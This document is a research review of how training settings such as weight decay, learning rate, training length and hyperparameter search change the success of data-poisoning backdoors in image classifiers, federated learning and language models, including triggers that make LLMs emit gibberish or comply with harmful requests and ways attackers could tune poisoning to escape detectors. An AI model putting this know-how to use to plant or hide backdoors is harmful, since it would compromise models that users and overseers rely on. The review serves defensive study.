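Here g_test is the gradient of the loss on the triggered test samples, and g_poison is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training samples. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. A penalty on large weights adds to this curvature, so the same gradient from the poisoned samples moves the weights less. The expression is a sum of influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how much a single training sample affects a prediction.

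The raw slope has no upper limit, so the researchers rescale it to −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ), which lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the classifier does not learn the trigger, and a value near 1 means that it learns the trigger very quickly. In the toy example, dL/dβ is −2p/λ, so the rescaled slope is 0.98, 0.70 and 0.13 for the three penalties used above.

The main experiments used linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with a curved decision boundary. Training these models is a convex problem, so any minimum is a global minimum. If training runs to completion, the learning rate and the number of steps should not affect the result, so these experiments isolate the effect of the penalty well.

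Each classifier separated two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, or tench (a fish) and garbage trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The classifiers used raw pixels for the digits and features from a pre-trained AlexNet for the other images.

The trigger was a 3×3 patch on MNIST, an 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern on Imagenette, usually added to 10% of the training images. Each class had its own trigger. A linear classifier adds the same amount to the score of every image that contains a given trigger, so one trigger cannot push the scores of the two classes in opposite directions.

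Cinà and colleagues found that stronger penalties flattened the learning curves. They also found a range of settings in which clean accuracy stayed high while the classifier misclassified few triggered samples. This range shrank when the attacker doubled the width of the patches or made the Imagenette pattern more visible. Many of the seven training samples that most influenced a prediction contained the trigger when the classifier was weakly regularized, but not when it was strongly regularized.

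The researchers advise victims to regularize as much as they can while keeping acceptable accuracy, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have automated a search for such settings. The paper that gives this advice calls the loss of accuracy negligible in one passage but describes a trade-off in another, so it is unclear how much accuracy the victim loses. It also states once that the favorable range for linear classifiers consists of weakly regularized models, which is probably a slip because it contradicts the paper's learning curves and conclusion.

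These results are direct evidence about weight decay, but they come from small two-class problems with a lot of poisoned data and a very wide range of λ values. The text gives ten values from 0.0001 to 100 for most classifiers, while some plots for the ridge classifier go up to 100,000.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) also tested penalties on weight size, against attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. The penalties helped considerably when the victim tuned their strength on a small set of trusted data, because tuning can reduce the errors these attacks cause on that data. The benefit may not carry over to backdoors, which cause almost no errors on the trusted data unless it includes triggered samples.

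### More epochs on poisoned images

For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the size of the network instead of λ, arguing that longer training and more neurons both allow a more complex decision rule. They retrained pre-trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks on all ten Imagenette classes, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Network | Poisoning rate | Attack success, 10 epochs | Attack success, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy, 10 epochs | Clean accuracy, 50 epochs |
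|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

Training five times as long raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 11 points at 5% poisoning, but by less than one point at 15%. Similarly, extra steps in the toy model matter most while it has seen little poison. The paper gives one figure for each combination and no estimate of the spread between runs, so the differences at 15% could easily be noise. Network choice mattered more than training length. At 5% poisoning and 10 epochs, the success rate was 30 points higher on ResNet50 than on ResNet18.

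Clean accuracy rose with attack success in every row. A victim who chose settings for accuracy would pick the larger network and the longer training, both of which helped the attacker. Stopping at 10 epochs would have lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points. At 15% poisoning, the shorter training gave almost no protection, which makes the tradeoff much worse than the one Cinà and colleagues found for convex classifiers.

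The slope measure also works less well here. The formula is unstable for deep networks, so the researchers estimated the slope by training with a small β. For ResNet18 after 10 epochs, the estimate at β = 0.01 was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although the attack succeeded 42% of the time at one rate and 88% at the other.

Extra training helps the attacker only if the data still contains the poison. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones et al., 2020) found that a few more epochs on a small set of clean images could make a backdoor ineffective without harming the network's performance. If the victim changed datasets during training, a paper that reports only the total number of epochs therefore omits how many of them used poisoned data.

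Attackers who control the training may want to keep it short. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) groups the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs as "training intensity". It argues that the default values in tests of backdoor detectors suit backdoor effectiveness and efficient training. An attacker who wanted to escape detection could use a small poisoning rate and learning rate, and stop training as soon as the backdoor worked. The paper found that training intensity strongly affected how hard a backdoor was to detect. The usual settings may therefore help an attacker who is measured only on attack success, but hurt one who also has to avoid a detector.

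### More clean text in language models

Longer training runs for large language models often use more text instead of repeating the same text, and the extra text dilutes the poison. If the penalty is negligible, doubling the clean data roughly halves p and doubles t, so w stays about the same in the toy model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this pattern in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They used three seeds per configuration, for a total of 72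 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this more than twentyfold difference had little effect on the result.

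When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned samples again largely determined the success rate. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

The toy model agrees with these results only when weight decay is too weak, or training too short, for the penalty to matter. With a strong penalty and long training, w would approach p / (p + λ), which falls as the poison becomes more dilute. The toy model also doesn't reproduce Souly and colleagues' finding that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, whereas in the toy model only the total number of poisoned samples matters.

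In the toy model without a penalty, the trigger's effect also never weakens, because w stops changing once the poisoned samples are gone. In real models it does weaken to some extent. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of this decline varied with how they had distributed the poisoned samples among the batches, but with only three such comparisons they did not draw a conclusion about the cause.

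### Why a large learning rate can work against a trigger

None of the experiments above varies only the learning rate. The best reasons to doubt the toy setup's results on learning rate come from research on ordinary training.

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a 7×7 patch to CIFAR-10 images as a second clue to the correct class. About 64% of the images showed both an object and a patch, 16% only a patch and 20% only an object. They then trained a WideResNet with either a small learning rate throughout or a large one that they lowered at epoch 30.

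The network with the small learning rate learned the patches very quickly. The other network largely ignored them until its rate dropped, and then memorized them. The small-rate network's early reliance on patches also did lasting harm to its accuracy on unpatched images, which was 70%, compared with about 83% for a network trained at the same rate on the full set of ordinary images.

In this experiment, the large learning rate delayed the learning of the patch but did not prevent it. Ordinary schedules end with a low learning rate, so a network has plenty of time to learn a patch after the drop. In the running example from the first section, the learning rate falls at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. If a trigger behaved like these patches, the attack success rate could be much lower in a run stopped at epoch 90 than in the full run.

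However, Li and colleagues deliberately made their patches hard to separate by class. A white square that always means "airplane" is much easier to fit, and their theory does not predict that a large learning rate would delay learning it.

More recent work found that large learning rates can have a lasting effect. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks rely less on features that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data, such as the color of a digit. They kept the learning rate constant in most experiments and trained until the network fitted every training image, so the networks with low rates had not just stopped too early. The result held for several convolutional networks and for a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of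 image network, which they trained with a different optimizer.

In their explanation, a network first learns the easy, misleading feature, and a high learning rate then makes its predictions very confident. The few training samples that contradict the feature (2.5% to 10% in their altered image datasets) therefore produce very large losses, which dominate the gradient and push the network toward the features that define the class.

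This explanation doesn't obviously apply to a trigger, even though a trigger resembles such a misleading feature. In a typical poisoned dataset, every image with the trigger has the target label, so no sample contradicts the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the effect could even be reversed, because the rare samples that contradict what the network has learned are the patched trucks labeled "airplane". If they dominated the gradient, the network would learn the trigger faster. Neither Li and colleagues nor Barsbey and colleagues trained on backdoored data, so their results are a reason to test the learning rate on such data, not a substitute for that test.

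The toy's prediction seems to hold for attackers who do the training themselves. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a finished model and needs no trigger at test time. A higher learning rate generally raised the attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy. At a rate of 0.00001, the model stayed close to its original state and the attack mostly failed. At 0.005, the attack worked very well, but clean accuracy fell enough that a user might notice. The attacker can pick the best rate between these two.

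### Other kinds of regularization

Researchers often use "regularization" for methods that have little in common with weight decay. Truong and colleagues tested four of them on ResNet-50 and two versions of NasNet, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of flower pictures. Logit squeezing penalizes large scores in the network's last layer. Manifold mixup blends two images' internal features instead of their pixels. Contrastive loss and soft-nearest-neighbors loss act on the distances between the features of different images.

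The four regularization methods usually reduced the success of backdoors, but some could have no effect or raise it slightly, so it is risky to treat regularization as a single defense. These results are not evidence about weight decay, which was not among the four methods.

Learning rate warmup, which starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it over the first part of training, seems minor but can also affect an attack's strength. One set of tests varied ten training choices, including batch size, augmentation and mixup, for a weak clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Suitable warmup settings strengthened the attack by 22% with one trigger pattern and 6% with another. Tuning the warmup to help a data-only attack means testing it under settings that favor the attacker. A weak attack also has more room to improve than one that already succeeds nearly every time, so the gains may not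 carry over to stronger attacks.

The choice of optimizer made little difference in *BackWeak* (2025), which plants a backdoor in one network so that a second network trained to imitate it also acquires the backdoor. SGD and Adam gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class set of ImageNet pictures. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam to keep the steps comparably small. With the same rate for both, a difference in step size could have been mistaken for an effect of the optimizer. This result covers only the attacker's fine-tuning, so it does not conflict with the convex polytope attack in the previous section, where the optimizer belonged to the victim's training.

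Large comparisons of backdoors have often focused on the trigger. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers for image classifiers, compares earlier studies by their datasets, models and poisoning rates, and by the color, shape, size, position and opacity of their triggers, but not by weight decay, learning rate or training length.

None of these experiments varies weight decay alone while a deep network trains from scratch on poisoned data. The nearest evidence comes from federated learning. When Lachnit and Karame raised the honest participants' weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001, the backdoor's peak success rate fell by 10.4 points, and the number of rounds it stayed above 50% success fell by 70%.

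## Searching for training settings that make a backdoor harder to plant

The experiments in the previous sections changed one or a few training settings at a time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied nine together, using a search program to look for combinations that kept a model accurate while making a backdoor harder to plant. They named the method Mithridates, after an ancient king rumored to have taken small doses of poison to build up immunity. They released the study in 2023 and published it in 2024 at CCS, a computer security conference.

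Mithridates is for engineers who are not security specialists. Many published defenses would require them to rebuild their training system. One defense trains 1,000 models and combines them, and another slows training by a factor of 3 to 12. Engineers already search for accurate settings, so Mithridates only adds backdoor resistance as a second goal of that search.

### A backdoor that is easy to learn

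An engineer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will try, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov test how well a model resists one that is very easy to learn. They assume that real attacks need more poisoned data. Their test backdoor overwrites 5% of each poisoned input with a fixed random pattern and changes the label to the target class.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32×32 pixels in three colors), so the pattern replaces about 154 consecutive numbers, or 5% of the image. It may therefore cover about five rows of pixels in only one of the three colors. In text, the pattern is a token that ordinary writing does not contain, repeated several times in a row. The paper's pseudocode inverts the mask and would overwrite the other 95% of the input, which is clearly a mistake.

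A larger pattern would be even easier to learn, but the researchers argue that an attacker who could cover more of the input would not need to poison the training data. Adversarial patches, patterns computed to mislead a network, cover 2% to 10% of an input and work on networks trained on clean data. A random pattern could act as such a patch by accident, so the researchers test the pattern on an unpoisoned model and replace it if the model already responds to it.

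### The poisoning curve and the resistance point

A single attack success rate is a poor measure of resistance, because most models reach 100% if the attacker poisons enough data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead train models at many poisoning rates and plot the attack success rate at each one. This poisoning curve starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off.

They define the resistance point as the curve's inflection point, the poisoning rate at which the attack success rate begins to rise more slowly. For simplicity, they also allow the midpoint between the lowest and highest success rates to be used instead. A higher resistance point means an attacker has to poison more data.

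The paper calculates the midpoint inconsistently. Its formula takes half the difference between the highest and lowest success rates, but its experiments use half the highest rate. If an unpoisoned network assigns 10% of triggered images to the target class and the highest rate is 100%, the formula gives 45% and the experiments' rule gives 50%, while the true midpoint is 55%.

The choice matters little when the attack success rate rises steeply with the poisoning rate, as it often does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three language models to summarize program code, using three kinds of trigger and 10,000 training samples. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, the attack success rate rose from zero to above 80% between poisoning rates of 0.03% (three samples) and 0.09% (nine samples).

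An attack may still work some of the time just below the resistance point. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that an attack on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 2.7%, half the time at 3.5% and nearly always at 4.2%. On a related model with 7 billion parameters, the attack worked half the time at a rate below 1%, so a resistance point measured on one model may not hold for another.

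### Two searches and two audits

Mithridates has four stages:

1. The engineer searches for the most accurate settings on data without the test backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models for this.
2. The engineer measures the resistance point under those settings. This first audit took 27 models, at poisoning rates that rose from 0.001% to 1%.
3. The engineer poisons the data at twice that resistance point and searches again, this time for settings that combine high clean accuracy with a low attack success rate. This took 360 models.
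4. The engineer measures the resistance point under the new settings, using test data that neither search has used.

The poisoning rate in the third stage has to be high enough for some models to learn the backdoor, or the search has nothing to improve. It also has to be low enough that some settings can keep the backdoor out without ruining clean accuracy.

The four stages involve training 513 models in total. A CIFAR-10 model took 8 to 10 minutes to train, so the whole procedure would take roughly eight or nine hours on the researchers' nine graphics cards.

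Some search programs can handle two goals at once. They return a Pareto frontier, a set of settings for which clean accuracy cannot improve without the attack success rate also rising. Other programs need a single score to maximize:

score = α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × attack success rate

The engineer sets α by deciding how much accuracy to give up. If a loss of Δ points of clean accuracy is acceptable in return for a drop of Δ* points in attack success, then

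α = Δ* / (Δ + Δ*)

With this α, the loss and the gain cancel out. In the paper's example, the engineer would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut attack success by 100 points, so α = 100/103, or about 0.97. The paper gives 0.967, which is slightly too low. One point of clean accuracy then counts as much as about 33 points of attack success.

The unequal weights are better than equal ones, which can rank a useless network above an accurate but backdoored one. At α = 0.5, a backdoored network with 89% clean accuracy and 100% attack success scores −5.5, while a network that guesses among ten classes, with 10% on both measures, scores 0.

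### Gains and their price in accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested Mithridates on four image datasets and one text dataset. For CelebA, the model classifies celebrity photos by whether the person is smiling. For RTE, the model predicts whether the second of two texts follows from the first. The sample counts below are the percentages multiplied by the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned samples | Gain |
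|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

The paper's text gives FashionMNIST's starting point as 0.27%, which would turn the gain into a loss. Two of its tables give 0.035%, so the text is probably wrong.

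The largest gain, on CIFAR-10, is the least certain because it starts from only three images. The gain would have been eightfold if it had started from two images and fourfold if it had started from four. The paper mentions no repeated runs, and chance matters most when the result depends on so few images. On RTE, accuracy was measured on about 166 test examples, so the loss of 1.3 points amounts to two examples and could easily be noise.

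The researchers then modified four other backdoors to need less poisoned data than usual and tried them on CIFAR-10. The first changes a single pixel. The second is *Narcissus*, a strong clean-label attack, with pixel changes of up to 32. The third moves and resizes its pattern from image to image. The fourth makes the model assign triggered images to one of two classes, depending on their true class.

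| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Poisoned images at the resistance point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 89.6% → 87.1% | 97 → 294 | 3.0× |
| Clean-label | 89.8% → 86.3% | 9 → 33 | 3.7× |
| Moving pattern | 89.2% → 86.1% | 128 → 388 | 3.0× |
| Two target classes | 89.3% → 86.0% | 27 → 72 | 2.7× |

All four backdoors needed more poisoned images than the test backdoor, both before and after the search. The new settings helped against each of them, even though the search had used only the test backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues also found that hard-to-see triggers need more poisoned images. For two attacks with such triggers, they raised their lower poisoning rate from 0.3% to 2% because networks had trouble learning the triggers.

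Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. Raising CIFAR-10's resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered clean accuracy by nearly 15 points, to 74.5%, and more than doubled the error rate. Raising it by a factor of about 100 left the network with 46.9% accuracy, too low for most victims to accept.

Changing the architecture may increase resistance with less loss of accuracy. In a small experiment on FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the search alter the network's layers and activation functions. The resistance point rose 6.9-fold and accuracy fell 0.9 points, compared with 3.4-fold and 2.2 points when the search could change only the training settings.

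### Which settings mattered

The researchers ranked the settings by applying fANOVA to the CIFAR-10 models from the second search. This statistical method estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from each setting by itself, averaged over the others.

| Setting | Range searched | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, Adam, Adadelta | 0.36 | 0.05 |
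| Label noise | 0 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Batch size | 16 to 256 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Schedule | Three types | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label noise means deliberately mislabeling some training samples. Gradient clipping limits the size of each training step, and gradient noise adds a random disturbance to the step.

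The optimizer mattered most for accuracy, but no setting stood out for resistance. Momentum scored highest, at 0.07, and five others scored between 0.04 and 0.06, so the order among them means little. The scores for resistance add up to only 0.37. If they are shares of the total variation, as is usual with this method, most of the variation came from combinations of settings. An engineer who tuned one setting at a time could miss the best combinations. The scores also don't show whether to raise or lower a setting, and the paper does not list the values that the search chose.

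Weight decay scored only 0.01, but the search was unlikely to reveal much of its effect. The score therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the previous section, where strong penalties kept simple classifiers from learning the trigger. If the search drew values evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about one in 13 was higher than the 0.0005 that Tajalli and colleagues used. Lachnit and Karame found a clear effect at 0.001, the top of the range. The models also trained for only 10 epochs, and a penalty has little effect in a short run.

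The learning rate may also matter less in other kinds of training. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia from earlier checkpoints, using either the model's original learning rate or the lower rate from the end of its training. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches at both rates, though the results were noisier at the higher one.

### How settings could make an attack look cheaper

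A researcher proposing an attack could run the same kind of search for settings that make a backdoor easier to plant. Suppose the researcher poisons 20 CIFAR-10 images with the clean-label trigger above. The attack would probably look strong under the first settings, where the resistance point is 9 images, and weak under the second, where it is 33. Clean accuracy differs between the two settings by only 3.5 points, less than the gap between many published CIFAR-10 networks.

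In this example, the settings that help the attacker are also more accurate, so a victim would choose them too, and they are not attacker-favorable as defined in the first section. To make an attack look easier than it would be against an ordinary victim, an author would need settings with an even lower resistance point. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not look for those, so their results show that the resistance point can vary severalfold at similar accuracy, but not how far an author could lower it.

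Wang and colleagues say they used a batch size of 1 by default partly because it made their attacks most effective. At 0.1% poisoning, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at batch size 1 to under 5% at batch size 32. They point out that developers with little graphics memory often have to use small batches, so some real victims would make the same choice.

This drop may come from the smaller number of training steps rather than from the batch size itself. With 10,000 samples and 10 epochs, a batch size of 1 gives 100,000 training steps and a batch size of 32 gives about 3,100. If the learning rate stayed the same, the large-batch models had much less opportunity to learn anything. One of the three, PLBART, fell from 18.3 to 2.7 on BLEU-4, a measure of how closely a summary matches a human-written one, and no victim would have kept a model that poor. The other two fell from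 about 19 to somewhat above 17, so their attack success dropped sharply with a moderate loss in summary quality.

### Short training and a fixed attacker

Mithridates did not search over training length. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their CIFAR-10 models for 10 epochs to save time and reached 89.3% clean accuracy, while Tajalli and colleagues reached 94.7% with a ResNet18 after 200 epochs. A victim who cared about accuracy would have trained for longer, so the starting settings in Mithridates differ somewhat from an ordinary victim's.

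Longer training could shrink the gain. Over 10 epochs, a network trained with 16 poisoned images processes a poisoned image 160 times. With only three poisoned images, it would reach that number after about 53 epochs. Only longer runs can show whether the resistant settings merely slow the learning of the trigger or change what the network finally learns. If they merely slow it, a victim who used them for 200 epochs might lose much of the protection; otherwise, the protection could last.

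Training for more epochs can weaken a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues poisoned five samples, the attack success rate on one model fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. They suspect the model had begun to memorize the five samples instead of learning their shared trigger.

The list of settings also leaves out random crops and flips, which had some of the largest effects in the experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues.

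When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, the resistant settings also lowered accuracy on cats, a drop that average accuracy does not show. This is expected, since settings that keep a network from learning from a few unusual images can also hinder it on a rare class. A victim should therefore check accuracy for each class before adopting such settings.

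The simulated attacker never responds to the victim's new settings. Lachnit and Karame object that attackers in federated learning can tune their own training in response. The objection is weaker for a data-only attacker, who has no training to tune. Such an attacker could still design the poisoned images for the settings the victim is likely to use, as Geiping and colleagues did for augmentation.

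The test backdoor also doesn't set a firm minimum for the amount of poison an attack needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the minimum it gives an empirical bound, which held for the four backdoors they tried. However, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that some attacks need only one poisoned sample. An attacker who crafts samples carefully may therefore need fewer than one who uses a random pattern.

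### Percentages and numbers of samples

A resistance point is a percentage, but the number of poisoned samples often matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. Wang and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 0.01% had no effect with 10,000 training samples, only one of which was poisoned. With 200,000 training samples, the same rate produced 20 poisoned samples, and the attack worked with every kind of trigger on two of the three models.

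*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that operate software tools, found the same in 161 training runs. It counted a backdoor as planted if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and near that boundary the random seed determined whether the backdoor was planted.

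Comparing datasets by percentage is therefore risky. ImageNet has the lowest resistance point in the first table above, but an attacker would need about 51 poisoned images there and only three on CIFAR-10. This doesn't affect the gains from Mithridates, because each gain compares two sets of settings on the same data. The results do weaken the paper's suggestion that engineers add trusted data to reduce the attacker's share, because adding data leaves the number of poisoned samples unchanged.

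### Later searches and a counterexample

No one seems to have directly replicated the Mithridates experiments. The closest extension outside federated learning is *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), which searched for settings that resist attacks on finished models, in which the attacker alters inputs but not the training data. Some of these attackers design the altered input on their own model, and a lower learning rate made the victim's model up to 64% more robust against them. Others design it by repeatedly querying the victim's model, and a higher learning rate made that model up to 28% more robust against them. The search found settings that balanced robustness to both, but tuning against only one kind of attack could make the other easier.

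Regularization can also strengthen a data poisoning attack. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an attack on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. With larger add-ons, penalizing the size of the weights strengthened the attack to the level seen with smaller add-ons. When the researchers trained the whole model, the attack was weak at every learning rate they tried. The attack differs from the image backdoors above, so these results don't contradict the gains on CIFAR-10.

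## Federated learning papers and the learning rate given to honest clients

Google uses federated learning to improve next-word suggestions on its phone keyboard while users' data stays on their phones. The standard method is federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of the participants, called clients. Each selected client trains the model on its own data for a few epochs and sends back the change in the weights, called its update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more influence to clients with more data, and adds the average to the shared model. Experiments typically simulate 100 clients, and the server picks 10 per round.

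An attacker can tune the training of the clients it controls, but the server sets the honest clients' learning rate, which the attacker can only observe. In a simulation, the researcher proposing the attack must choose that rate. Lachnit and Karame looked at how researchers had chosen it and how much it affects the results.

### The settings in 15 papers

Lachnit and Karame found 182 papers on attacks and defenses in federated learning, published at leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 31 proposed a new backdoor attack on the kind of system described above. Twenty had public code, and 15 of those 20 attacked classification models. For each of the 15, the researchers listed the training settings of honest and malicious clients, using the code where it disagreed with the paper.

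Honest clients train for two local epochs in 12 of the papers and with a momentum of 0.9 in 13. Their learning rate varies much more. Seven papers use a constant 0.1, one uses 0.01, two use 0.001, and the other five change the rate during training. Malicious clients train for 1 to 15 local epochs.

The variety in learning rates does not in itself favor attackers. In at least five of the papers, honest clients have a higher learning rate than malicious ones, and in DarkFed the honest rate is 20 times as high.

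For their experiments, Lachnit and Karame chose the four most recent attacks that fitted their assumptions:

- A3FL optimizes the trigger so that it would still work if the server tried to train the model to ignore it.
- Chameleon makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of the target class.
- DarkFed needs no real training data and plants the backdoor with synthetic images.
- FCBA splits the trigger into four pieces and has malicious clients train on different combinations of them.

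### The A3FL schedule

*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) has the most unusual learning rate schedule of the four papers. It reported that its backdoor lasted far longer than those of four rival attacks. In one test, the researchers compromised five of 100 clients and used a defense that limits the size of updates. The backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time 1,000 rounds after the attack ended. They wrote that such results challenge the consensus that backdoors in federated learning quickly vanish.

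The paper states that clients train with a learning rate of 0.01 and that malicious clients use the same settings as honest ones unless otherwise mentioned. The attack runs from round 1,900 to round 2,000, and the paper mentions no change in the learning rate at that point.

The schedule that Lachnit and Karame list for the honest clients is different. From round 1,500 the rate falls slowly from 0.02, which would bring it to about 0.015 by round 1,900. When the attack starts, it drops to 0.002 and stays there. The honest clients' steps therefore become about seven times smaller just as the attack begins, and they remain small throughout the period in which the researchers measure how long the backdoor lasts. (The formula listed for the first 1,500 rounds gives negative learning rates, so it must contain a misprint, but those rounds come before the attack.)

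Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with the honest clients' learning rate held constant at 0.02. The average success rate after the attack fell by about 42%. The 50% lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack ends until the success rate last exceeds 50%, fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

The fall in lifespan must be relative, since a lifespan is a number of rounds. The other two figures could be relative or in percentage points. Lachnit and Karame usually write "percentage points" for differences between accuracies, which suggests that these two figures are relative, but they use a plain percent sign for such differences in one table. In a later experiment, A3FL's average success after the attack was 74.5% under its original settings. From there, a relative fall of 42% would leave about 43%, and a fall of 42 points would leave about 32%.

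The rerun also changed the ratio between the honest and malicious clients' learning rates. The malicious clients stayed at 0.002, while the honest clients' rate rose from 0.002 to 0.02. A real attacker would have seen the new rate and could have raised its own.

It is also unclear whether the original schedule favors the attacker in the sense of the first section. Trainers often lower the learning rate late in training to improve accuracy, and here the constant rate made the model less accurate. A victim who wanted accuracy might well have lowered the rate at some point, though probably not suddenly, just as an attacker appeared.

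The low learning rate also cannot fully explain A3FL's long lifespan. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the other four backdoors fell below 50% success soon after the attack ended. If all five attacks ran under the same schedule, A3FL's first-place ranking may be correct even if its lifespan is exaggerated. The attack's main new component explains only part of that lifespan. In a test with 20 compromised clients, the success rate after 1,000 rounds was 84.7% with this component and 69.0% without it.

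### Why larger honest updates weaken a backdoor

Suppose each client takes a single training step and malicious clients make up a share α of the average. The server's update is then

new weights = old weights − (1 − α) · η_h · g_h − α · η_m · g_m

Here η_h and η_m are the honest and malicious learning rates, and g_h and g_m are the gradients of the two groups' losses. In the simplest case, the gradients are equally large and point in opposite directions. The model then moves the attacker's way only if

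α · η_m > (1 − α) · η_h

If 10% of the clients are malicious and their gradients are equal and opposite to the honest ones, their learning rate has to be more than nine times the honest rate to outweigh the honest updates. Real gradients conflict only partly, so an attacker can succeed with a much lower rate, but a higher honest rate still dilutes the malicious updates.

The inequality depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the honest rate doubles, an attacker can double its own rate to keep the ratio the same, as long as its training stays stable. Once the attack has ended, α is zero and the attacker can no longer respond. Only honest clients then update the model, and if their training works against the backdoor, a rate ten times as high should undo it roughly ten times as fast. Dilution is therefore a stronger reason to expect a higher honest rate to shorten the backdoor's lifespan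 than to expect it to lower the success rate during the attack.

Lachnit and Karame's second reason is that a high learning rate regularizes the model, so it learns more general features and is less open to a backdoor. Evidence for this in ordinary training is mixed, as described earlier. Lachnit and Karame also simulated both tasks with a very small network with only two inputs. A higher learning rate for honest clients raised the attacker's loss, and beyond some point the attacker could gain little by raising its own rate.

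### Changing one setting at a time

To test this on real attacks, Lachnit and Karame moved all four into one framework. They trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, each holding a different mix of classes. Ten clients were malicious. After 1,000 rounds of honest training, the model had a clean accuracy of 86.1%. The attack then lasted 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 without the attacker. The honest clients' learning rate shrank by 0.1% per round, so a starting rate of 0.1 had fallen to about 0.037 when the attack began.

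For each setting used for honest clients, the researchers tried several for malicious clients. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the attacker's best average success rate during the attack fell.

| Change in the honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
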